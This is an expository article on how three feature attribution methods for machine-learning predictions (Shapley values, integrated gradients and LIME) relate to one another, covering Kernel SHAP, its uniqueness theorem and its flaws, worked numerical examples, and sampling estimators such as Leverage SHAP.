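# How Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME are related

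## The three methods and what each one computes

A machine-learning model takes an input with many features and returns a number, such as a credit score computed from an applicant's income and debts. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, measuring how much each contributed to a particular prediction. Shapley values, integrated gradients (IG) and LIME are three well-known ways to compute one. Shapley values come from game theory, IG from calculus and LIME from regression, but under the right settings one method is provably a special case, a limit or an approximation of another.

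The model is a function $f$, and $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is the input whose prediction is being explained. The output $f(x)$ is a single real number. A classifier has one score per class, so the user picks a class and explains its score. All three methods explain one prediction at a time from a trained model, so income can get a large number for one applicant and zero for another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes this task from causal analysis, which studies how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. An attribution splits up an output the model has already produced, and does not by itself predict how paying off a debt would change the score.

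### What each method needs from the model

People often call a neural network a black box because nobody can make sense of its millions of parameters, even with full access to them. A stricter meaning, that the user can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, matters more for choosing a method. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) distinguishes three settings. A white-box user has the model's internals and its training data, a grey-box user has only the internals, and a "doubly black-box" user has neither and can only query the model.

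LIME and Shapley values require only queries to the model. IG needs the gradient of $f$, meaning its slope with respect to each feature, at a series of points. In practice this requires access to the model's internals, because software computes gradients by working backwards through the network's layers. A user who can only query the model can estimate a slope by changing one feature slightly and querying again, but this takes at least one extra query per feature at every point, so images require a very large number of queries. The output of a model built from decision trees is flat nearly everywhere and changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, point out that IG on a random forest is therefore zero for every feature.

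Idé and Abe classify Shapley values as unusable without training data because they use a version that averages the model's output over the data distribution. The version that compares $x$ with one fixed reference input needs no data.

### Baselines, masks and value functions

Crediting a feature with part of a prediction requires some idea of what the model would have returned without it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) compare this to the way people blame a cause by imagining the same situation without it. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing value, so a reference input called the baseline, $x'$, supplies a replacement. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for image networks and vectors of zeros in place of word embeddings for text networks. They advise developers to check that the model's score on the baseline is close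 to zero.

A mask $z$ is a string of ones and zeros, one digit per feature. A one keeps the feature's value from $x$ and a zero replaces it with the value from $x'$. With $x=(3,5)$ and $x'=(1,1)$, the mask 10 produces the input $(3,1)$. There are $2^n$ masks, and the inputs they produce are the corners of a box with $x'$ and $x$ at opposite corners.

A value function $v$ puts the same thing in the language of sets. For any set $S$ of features, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. With a single baseline,

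$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S}),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The features in $S$ take their values from $x$ and the rest take theirs from $x'$, so $v(\varnothing)=f(x')$ and $v(N)=f(x)$. One can also fill the gaps with many different values and average the outputs. That choice can change the attributions a great deal, but a single baseline is enough to define the methods.

### Shapley values

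Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept of cooperative game theory. In that setting, the members of $N$ are players, $v(S)$ is what the coalition $S$ can earn on its own, and the problem is to divide the whole group's earnings. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the idea to single predictions, with feature values as the players.

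The easiest way to understand the value is through orderings. Start at the baseline and put the features in some order. Switch them one at a time from their baseline value to their value in $x$, and record how much the output changes at each switch. That change is the feature's marginal contribution in this ordering. It usually depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all $n!$ orderings:

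$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orderings}}\big[v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the set of features that precede $i$.

Many orderings share the same $P_i$. If a particular set $S$ comes before $i$, its members can appear in $|S|!$ different orders and the features after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. Collecting the equal terms gives the subset form, which is the one most papers print:

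$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Idé and Abe explain that these weights amount to averaging the marginal contributions over all sets of each size, then averaging the results over the sizes. Every size therefore counts equally, and a set's weight depends on how many sets share its size. With ten features, the empty set has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 possible sets of four has a weight of 1/1260.

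Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, named the single-baseline version Baseline Shapley. For two features, as Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, write it out, the sum has only two terms:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x'_2)-f(x'_1,x'_2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(x'_1,x_2)\big].$$

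The main practical difficulty is the number of queries. An exact computation needs the output at all $2^n$ corners of the box, which is about a million queries for 20 features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided this by sampling, but sampling can also require many queries. Sundararajan and colleagues note that even a single ordering takes 10,000 calls to the network for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

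### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues published IG in 2017 to fix a problem with a simpler method, which uses the gradient at the input $x$. Their counterexample is the one-feature function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the simpler method assigns the feature zero attribution, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

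IG collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along the straight line between them. In the counterexample, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. IG multiplies this average by the change in the feature, which is 2, and gives 1, the full change in the output.

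This is no coincidence. As $\alpha$ grows, every feature moves at once, and the chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)=\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $f(x)-f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the $\mathrm{IG}_i$ on the right. The right side is a line integral of the gradient, and $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is feature $i$'s part of that integral.

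For this argument, Sundararajan and colleagues require a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere. This covers the usual networks, but the condition is slightly too weak. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ meets it because its kink lies only where $x_1=x_2$, a set of zero area, but the function is not differentiable anywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) closes the gap by requiring that $f$ either be continuously differentiable everywhere, or have bounded slope and be differentiable at almost every point of each line in question. By convention, software still returns a gradient at a kink, but the theorem does not cover the result.

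To compute IG, a user takes evenly spaced points on the line, averages the gradients there and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The attributions should sum to roughly $f(x)-f(x')$, and if they don't, the user adds points. Economists know the formula as the Aumann–Shapley method, from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and use it to divide the cost of a project among participants with different demands.

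### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a statistical route. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of $f$ around $x$ and presents its coefficients as the explanation. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default procedure for images:

1. Perturb the input. Cut the image into patches of similar colour ("superpixels") and draw random masks in which each patch is on with probability 1/2. Where a patch is off, fill it with its own average colour, or with a fixed colour that the user chose.
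2. Query the model on each of these masked images, 1,000 by default.
3. Weight each masked image by its closeness to the original. The weight is $\pi(z)=\exp(-D(z)^2/2\nu^2)$, where $D(z)$ is one minus the square root of the share of patches still on, and the bandwidth $\nu$ is 0.25.
4. Fit a linear function of the mask, $g(z)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j z_j$, by weighted least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. The attribution of patch $j$ is $\beta_j$.

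An image with half its patches off has a weight of about 0.5. The baseline, which has all of them off, has a weight of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, so it has almost no effect on the fit.

The original paper states the method more generally, as a search for the function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(h(z))-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),$$

where $h(z)$ is the input that the mask $z$ produces and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used $\Omega$ to cap the number of features, so that a reader sees perhaps ten words of a document and not hundreds. For text their mask switches words on and off, whatever representation the classifier uses internally. They concede that no linear explanation will be faithful if $f$ bends sharply even close to $x$, and suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user. The weights are a matter of judgement too.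 Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found weights for which the same regression returns Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP.

Idé and Abe describe a variant of LIME for numerical features that does not use masks. It draws about 1,000 points near $x$, queries the model on each, and fits a linear function of the features themselves. As the sampling region shrinks around $x$ and the penalty goes to zero, the coefficients approach the gradient of $f$ at $x$. Idé and Abe list LIME as baseline-free because this variant needs no baseline. The label does not fit the masked version, where the fill colour acts as a baseline.

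### Four rules

In much of the theory, attribution methods are judged by which rules they satisfy. Four rules matter most, and each has several names in the literature.

| Rule | What it requires | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | The attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. | completeness, efficiency, local accuracy, summation to delta |
| Dummy rule | A feature that $f$ does not use gets zero. | null player axiom, sensitivity(b) |
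| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes $f$, and they have equal values in $x$ and equal values in $x'$, they get equal attributions. | symmetry preservation |
| Linearity | The attributions for $a f_1+b f_2$ are $a$ times those for $f_1$ plus $b$ times those for $f_2$. | additivity, for plain sums |

"Efficiency" and "null player" are game theorists' terms, and Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists both as axioms alongside symmetry and additivity. Shapley used only three axioms. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, efficiency means that if only the players in a set $T$ affect the earnings, their shares add up to $v(T)$. This version of efficiency implies the null player axiom, because adding an idle player to $T$ leaves $v(T)$ unchanged, so that player's share must be zero.

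Baseline Shapley satisfies all four rules, and so does IG wherever its smoothness conditions hold. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem that only one method obeys his axioms, because the theorem covers methods that use only the value function $v$, which gives the model's output only at the corners of the box. IG uses slopes in the interior, and $v$ contains no information about those.

LIME has weaker guarantees. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that its coefficients are linear in the model when the number of samples is large and there is no regularization penalty. If the user also caps the number of features, the coefficients are no longer linear in the model, because the choice of features depends on $f$. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual weights don't guarantee the sum rule.

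### A linear model by hand

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model of two investments that is small enough to work through completely. It predicts the capital after ten years as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2.$$

Someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, and the baseline is no investment. The outputs at the four corners of the box are then $f(0,0)=0$, $f(100{,}000,0)=105{,}000$, $f(0,1{,}000)=10{,}000$ and $f(100{,}000,1{,}000)=115{,}000$.

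Baseline Shapley averages each investment's marginal contribution over the two orders in which the investments can be added. Adding the first investment before the second raises the capital from 0 to 105,000, and adding it after the second raises the capital from 10,000 to 115,000. The marginal contribution is 105,000 in both orders, so the average is also 105,000. The same steps give 10,000 for the second investment.

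For IG, the slopes are 1.05 and 10 at every point on the line, so these are also the average slopes. Multiplying them by the changes of 100,000 and 1,000 gives 105,000 and 10,000 again.

LIME with masks fits a linear function to the four corner outputs. Only $g(z)=105{,}000\,z_1+10{,}000\,z_2$ passes through all four exactly, so without a penalty the regression returns it whatever the weights are. Garreau and Mardaoui prove more generally that, on a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a patch doesn't depend on the bandwidth and equals the sum, over the patch's pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement.

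For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$ and any number of features, then, the three methods agree on

$$w_i\,(x_i-x'_i).$$

Lundberg and Lee's version averages over the data and assumes independent features. It has the same form, but with the feature's mean in place of $x'_i$.

The continuous variant of LIME gives different values from the other methods. It fits a linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ themselves, and the best fit is $f$, so the coefficients are just the slopes $w_i$, 1.05 and 10. This reverses the ranking, because the second investment has by far the larger slope but the first makes by far the larger contribution.

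### Contribution and slope

Neither ranking is wrong, because contributions show where the 115,000 dollars came from, while slopes show where to put the next dollar. Ancona and colleagues call contributions "global" attributions and slopes "local" ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts these terms and argues that the two kinds must be compared separately. The terms are confusing, because all three methods are local in the more common sense of explaining a single prediction.

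A contribution depends on the baseline. If the investor would have made the first investment in any case, a sensible baseline is $(100{,}000,0)$, and the contributions become 0 and 10,000 while the slopes stay at 1.05 and 10. A slope, however, depends on the units. Suppose a building uses 9 more kilowatt-hours for every degree Celsius. In Fahrenheit the slope is 5, but the contribution of a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, or 50 to 68 Fahrenheit, is 90 kilowatt-hours on both scales. Sundararajan and Najmi call this independence from units, which slopes lack, affine scale invariance and count it among the properties an attribution ought to have.

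Confusing a feature's slope with its contribution to a prediction leads to odd explanations. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested plain gradients, and a smoothed version of them, on a regression problem with three linear effects. Both methods gave each of those features a score of about one at every input, regardless of the feature's value. The score is correct as a slope but useless for explaining what the feature did to a particular prediction, and the paper rejects gradients for that purpose. Ancona and colleagues mention one use for slopes, the search for adversarial inputs, where an attacker wants the smallest change that will flip the output.

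Multiplying a slope by $x_i-x'_i$ gives the contribution if and only if the model is linear. Otherwise the product can be far off. For $f(x)=x^2$ with input 3 and baseline 0, the slope at the input is 6, so the product is 18, but the contribution is 9.

### Where the agreement ends

Curvature like this makes slopes differ from contributions, but the methods that compute contributions still give the same results. Feng and colleagues show that Baseline Shapley and IG agree on every additive model, meaning any sum $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$ of differentiable functions of one feature each. Both give feature $i$ the amount $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x'_i)$. LIME with masks does too, because switching feature $i$ on always adds that amount to the output, so the output is exactly linear in the mask.

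The methods give different results when features interact. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$, a form that Feng and colleagues analyse, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, but only if both features change. Their formulas give 1/2 to each feature under Baseline Shapley, and 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$ under IG. The continuous variant of LIME approaches the slopes at the input, which are 1 and 2. LIME with masks, the default image weights and no penalty gives each feature a coefficient of about 0.999, so the coefficients sum to almost 2 even though the output rises by only 1. These weights give the baseline almost no influence on the fit, so each coefficient is close to the drop in output from switching off one feature alone, which is 1 for either feature.

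## Kernel SHAP: Shapley values from LIME's regression

In the last example, LIME's coefficients sum to almost 2 because of its default weights. With Kernel SHAP's weights, the same regression gives each feature 1/2, which matches Baseline Shapley. Lundberg and Lee arrived at these weights through a broader claim that many attribution methods share one form, and that within that form only Shapley values have a short list of desirable properties.

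### One form for six methods

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple function $g$ that stands in for $f$ around one input. They call a method additive if its $g$ is linear in the mask:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i z_i.$$

The constant $\phi_0$ is the output of $g$ when every feature is absent, and $\phi_i$ is what feature $i$ adds when it is present. They place six earlier methods in this class:

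- LIME, whose regression fits a function of exactly this form.
- DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's activations on $x$ with those on a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers. Its contributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the output at the reference.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older backward-pass method, equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.
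- Shapley regression values, which retrain the model on every subset of the features and apply Shapley's formula to the predictions of the retrained models.
- Shapley sampling values, the method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which fills in absent features from the training data instead of retraining, and samples the terms of the formula.
- Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework that contains nearly the same sampling scheme.

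Membership in this class is a weak condition, because any $n$ numbers and a constant define such a $g$. IG is not one of the six listed methods, but it also belongs to the class if we set $\phi_0=f(x')$. The six methods share this form of explanation but tie $g$ to the model in different ways. LIME fits $g$ to the model's output on many masks, while DeepLIFT's sum rule constrains it at only two, the all-on and all-off masks. The main results of the 2017 paper are two theorems about explanations of this form.

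### The uniqueness theorem and its missing axiom

The first theorem uses three properties. Local accuracy is the sum rule, which requires $\phi_0$ and the attributions to add up to $f(x)$. Missingness gives zero to a feature that is absent from $x$, such as a vocabulary word that a document doesn't contain. It imposes no constraint when $x$ has a value for every feature.

Consistency is a condition on the attributions of two models, $f$ and $f'$. If switching on feature $i$ raises the output of $f'$ by at least as much as that of $f$, whichever other features are on, then the attribution of $i$ must be at least as large for $f'$ as for $f$. For example, if a bank adds a bonus for high income to its scoring formula and changes nothing else, a high earner's attribution for income must not fall.

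According to the theorem, once the user has decided how to fill in absent features, exactly one additive method has all three properties, and its $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any other additive method, including LIME with its usual weights, violates local accuracy or consistency.

This theorem is false as stated. It derives from a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, who characterised the Shapley value by efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition that corresponds to consistency. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry is redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$. In their example, absent features are zero with probability close to one; a baseline of zeros gives exactly the attributions below. Their counterexample credits each feature with its marginal contribution in the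 single ordering $x_1,x_2,x_3$. The output stays at 0 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are switched on and rises to 1 when $x_3$ is added, so the attributions are $(0,0,1)$, whereas the Shapley values are $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$.

The fixed-ordering method has all three properties. Its attributions add up to the full change because each step starts where the last one ended. A feature missing from $x$ changes nothing at its step. Since each attribution is a single marginal contribution, it cannot fall when all of that feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Any other ordering, or any fixed mixture of orderings, also works, so infinitely many methods satisfy the theorem's conditions. These methods also satisfy the dummy rule and linearity, and only symmetry rules out all of them except the Shapley value.

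In his University of Amsterdam bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, Van Batenburg (2025) reaches the same conclusion with his own counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored as a fourth property. He also corrects the weights in the formula. The 2017 version sums over masks that contain feature $i$ but uses the weights for sets that exclude it, so the full mask's weight requires the factorial of $-1$, which is undefined.

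This is easy to fix by requiring symmetry, which few people would want to give up. But the fix weakens the conclusion about other methods, because a method that differs from the Shapley value may now violate only symmetry.

The theorem also covers only methods that apply Shapley's formula to the model as a whole. Lundberg and Lee used it to motivate Deep SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that computes Shapley values for each component of a network and chains them together. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Deep SHAP can give different attributions for the same function, depending on how the network arranges its arithmetic. If a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$ as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, Deep SHAP gives half the output to $x_3$ and half to the product $x_1x_2$, then splits the product's half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The attributions are therefore $(1/4,1/4,1/2)$. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$,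 they are $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$.

### The Shapley kernel

The second theorem gives the settings under which LIME's regression returns Shapley values. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero, the error is squared error, and a mask with $k$ of the $n$ features on has the weight

$$\pi(k)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

This weighting function is the Shapley kernel. With ten features, a mask with one or nine features on has weight 0.1, and a mask with five on has weight about 0.0014. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are turned off, but the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so an input that keeps only one feature of $x$ counts as much as an input that has lost only one. The regression is therefore no longer local in LIME's sense.

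At $k=0$ and $k=n$ the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error on those two masks would make the loss infinite, so the fit has to match $v$ exactly on both. This forces $\phi_0=v(\varnothing)$ and makes the attributions add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. In practice, software avoids the infinite weights by fixing $\phi_0$ at the baseline output, replacing one coefficient with the required total minus the others, and running an ordinary weighted regression for the remaining coefficients.

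The theorem holds for any value function. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through conditional expectations, but their Kernel SHAP computation assumes that features are independent, which can give different values.

### Why the regression returns Shapley values

Musco and Witter (2024) give a short proof by matrix algebra in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. The result also follows from comparing features two at a time.

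Start from the best-fitting coefficients and move a tiny amount of credit from feature $j$ to feature $i$. The total does not change, so the constraint still holds. The fitted value changes only on masks where exactly one of the two features is on. At the minimum, a small move in either direction cannot reduce the error, so the weighted errors on masks with $i$ but not $j$ must add up to the same amount as those on masks with $j$ but not $i$. These masks come in pairs $T\cup\{i\}$ and $T\cup\{j\}$, where $T$ is a set of other features, and both members of a pair have the same weight because they have the same size. Solving for the difference between the coefficients gives

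$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{\sum_{T}\pi(|T|+1)\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\big]}{\sum_{T}\pi(|T|+1)},$$

with $T$ running over all subsets of $N\setminus\{i,j\}$. So the difference is a weighted average of how much more $i$ is worth than $j$ when added to the same set. This much is true for any weights that depend only on the size of the mask, provided the fit obeys the sum constraint.

The Shapley kernel determines which average it is. A little algebra turns the kernel into

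$$\pi(|T|+1)=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-2}{|T|}},$$

which means that every size of $T$ counts equally, and that sets of the same size share their portion equally. Now take the subset formula for the Shapley value of $i$ and subtract the one for $j$. The terms $v(T)$ and $v(T\cup\{i,j\})$ cancel, and the weights that remain are $1/\big((n-1)\binom{n-2}{|T|}\big)$, the same average. The regression coefficients and the Shapley values therefore have the same pairwise differences. They also have the same total, $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, so they are the same numbers.

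### A three-feature example

Take $v=z_1z_2$ with a third feature that the model ignores. The output is 1 if the first two features are both on and 0 otherwise. Two of the eight masks, 000 and 111, give the constraints $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3=1$. For the other six, the kernel gives $2/(3\cdot1\cdot2)=1/3$ at $k=1$ and $2/(3\cdot2\cdot1)=1/3$ at $k=2$, so they all weigh the same. The regression minimises

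$$\tfrac13\big[\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2+\phi_3^2+(1-\phi_1-\phi_2)^2+(\phi_1+\phi_3)^2+(\phi_2+\phi_3)^2\big].$$

The first two features play the same role, so set $\phi_1=\phi_2=a$ and $\phi_3=1-2a$. The bracket becomes $2a^2+2(1-2a)^2+2(1-a)^2$. Its derivative is $24a-12$, which is zero at $a=1/2$. The attributions are $(1/2,1/2,0)$, which are the Shapley values, and the idle feature gets zero.

The linear function behind these numbers describes the model poorly. It predicts 1/2 for the masks 100, 010, 101 and 011, where the true output is 0, so it is wrong on four of the six. When the regression uses all the masks, the coefficients are exact however bad the fit is. The bad fit matters a great deal when the user can evaluate only a sample of the masks.

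### Where the result came from

The economists Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau had already shown in 1988 that the Shapley value solves a constrained least-squares problem of this kind. Lundberg and Lee write in a footnote that they discovered the parallel while preparing their manuscript.

A year before their well-known 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee (2016) had already stated the same kernel in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, under the name "expectation Shapley values", and still listed symmetry among the axioms. In the first version of the 2017 paper, they proved the kernel theorem only for up to ten inputs and checked it on thousands of random models above that. The final version has a general proof, which van Batenburg considers incomplete and fills in. The link to LIME was new in 2017, and it turned a fact about cooperative games into a practical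 way to explain a model by querying it.

### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee tested the method's efficiency on two decision trees, explaining a single input for each. One tree used all 10 of its features and the other used only 3 of 100. They ran each estimator 200 times at each number of queries and plotted the spread. Kernel SHAP came close to the true values with fewer queries than sampling Shapley's formula directly, while LIME converged to values clearly different from the true ones. In the 2016 version of the experiment, LIME's weights reversed the sign of some effects on the 10-feature tree.

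Two trees and two inputs are weak evidence for a general claim about efficiency. The regression also benefited from a debiased lasso, which favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients and so suits a tree that ignores 97 of its 100 features. Later, larger comparisons have confirmed the advantage without the lasso.

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with how people divide a simple model's output among its inputs. They recruited people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Thirty people divided up the sickness score of a patient with both fever and cough, where the score is 2 with both symptoms, 5 with either alone, and 0 with neither. Another 52 people divided five dollars among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and had together earned one dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. In both studies, the most common answer agreed much better with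 SHAP than with the alternatives.

Each symptom raises the sickness score when alone and lowers it when added to the other. The Shapley value of fever is the average of $5-0$ and $2-5$, which is 1, and the same goes for cough. But the two symptoms are interchangeable, so anyone who divides the 2 points and treats them alike will also answer 1 and 1. The task told people to divide the output, which builds in the sum rule. The study can therefore be evidence against a method that breaks that rule, such as LIME, but not evidence for the Shapley value over any other symmetric way to divide a total.

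The money story is more informative. Its Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, because the two better men share the first four dollars equally and the best man alone gets the fifth. Someone could reasonably have given all five dollars to the best man, or divided them in proportion to the scores, so agreement with Shapley is evidence of how people share credit. The story is also close to the problem Shapley's axioms were written for, the fair division of joint earnings.

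Lundberg and Lee justify the test by assuming that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. Their participants understood the model because they had just read the complete rule. Users of attribution methods usually don't understand their model, and neither study measured whether Shapley values help such users predict or correct it. Reporting only the most common answer also hides how many people disagreed.

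A third experiment examined the behaviour of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Lundberg and Lee masked the 20% of pixels ranked best by each method for turning an 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the network's log odds. Across 20 images, methods closer to Shapley values did better.

### From the theorem to an estimator

The exact regression needs all $2^n$ masks, as many as Shapley's formula. Kernel SHAP uses fewer queries by drawing masks at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel, and fitting the constrained regression to that sample. Each query then helps determine all $n$ attributions.

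Covert and Lee (2020) proved in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the estimates obtained with this sampling converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but they could not establish whether the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated runs with a limited sample. They therefore built a provably unbiased version, but across four datasets it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. In 250 runs on a census dataset, the original's error came almost entirely from random variation rather than bias, so they recommend the original.

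They also gave users a way to tell when to stop sampling. Their procedure estimates the standard deviation of each attribution as samples come in, and stops when the largest is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attribution. The same estimates provide confidence intervals. For the original estimator, this relied on the empirical observation that the variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, has since derived the estimator's large-sample behaviour.

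### Pairing each mask with its complement

Covert and Lee's simplest and most effective improvement was to query each sampled mask together with its complement, with every one and zero swapped. This cut the number of samples that Kernel SHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, depending on the dataset, and by 9 on average. They could prove a benefit only for the unbiased version, and only under a condition on the model.

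*PolySHAP* (2026) supplies a reason: pairing accounts for all interactions between two features at no extra cost. The three-feature example shows how. When a mask and its complement are both in the sample, the sum constraint makes the fit depend only on the difference between their outputs. For $v=z_1z_2$ this difference is

$$z_1z_2-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)=z_1+z_2-1,$$

which is linear, so a linear regression can fit it perfectly. The two pairs 100 with 011 and 010 with 101 are enough to return $(1/2,1/2,0)$ exactly. The masks 100, 010 and 001 without their complements all have output 0, and the regression can then do no better than give 1/3 to every feature, including the idle one.

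If a model has no interactions, so that its output is exactly linear in the mask, sampling causes no error once the sampled masks are varied enough to determine the coefficients. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirmed this for linear models on two datasets, where Kernel SHAP's relative error was at most $1.1\times10^{-14}$, the level of rounding errors.

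### Leverage scores and error guarantees

Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. The theorem requires the kernel as a weight in the regression, but a user can draw masks from another distribution and reweight them to compensate. Musco and Witter chose the distribution using leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how much a single row of data can influence a regression. Computing leverage scores for $2^n$ rows is normally infeasible, but here the score of a mask with $k$ features on is just $1/\binom{n}{k}$. To sample by leverage, one picks a size from 1 to $n-1$ uniformly at random, then a random mask of that size. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large masks more often than leverage sampling does. With 100 features, it draws masks of size 1 about 25 times as often as masks of size 50.

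The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, also uses pairs and avoids drawing the same mask twice. Musco and Witter tested it on eight datasets with tree-based models, for which a specialised algorithm computes the exact Shapley values. On average its squared error was half that of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the widely used SHAP software library. The mean errors for three of the datasets, with ten queries per feature and relative to the squared size of the true attributions, separate the effects of the two ideas:

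| Estimator | California | Adult | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, plain | 0.0300 | 0.0596 | 0.118 |
| Kernel SHAP with pairs | 0.0007 | 0.0064 | 0.026 |
| Kernel SHAP, SHAP library | 0.0030 | 0.0104 | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP without pairs | 0.0124 | 0.0425 | 0.067 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.014 |

Pairing does most of the work, and leverage sampling adds a smaller gain on top.

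Leverage SHAP also came with a guarantee for a limited number of queries, which Kernel SHAP lacked at the time. With a number of queries on the order of $n\log n+n/\epsilon$, and with any fixed probability of success, the estimate $\tilde\phi$ satisfies

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

The factor $\gamma$ measures the error of the best linear fit to the model's outputs on all masks, relative to the size of the fitted values after subtracting an equal split of the total. It is zero for an additive model and 3 in the three-feature example. On four small datasets, Musco and Witter found median values of $\gamma$ between 0.14 and 0.40, and values below 1 for at least three quarters of the inputs. In a separate experiment, they varied $\gamma$ directly, and the error of every regression-based estimator grew with it. So interactions, which cause the three families of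 methods to disagree, also make Shapley values harder to estimate by regression.

For example, if $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.4$, the bound allows a relative squared error of 0.04, which is an error of 20% of the length of the attribution vector. Because the bound applies to the vector as a whole, a small attribution can still be off by several times its own size or have the wrong sign. No efficient method can rule this out for every model, as Musco and Witter explain with a value function that is zero on every set except possibly one. The Shapley values are all zero if that set does not exist, and some are nonzero if it does, so getting each attribution right to within a constant factor requires finding the set. For a model that one can only query, this can take about $2^n$ queries.

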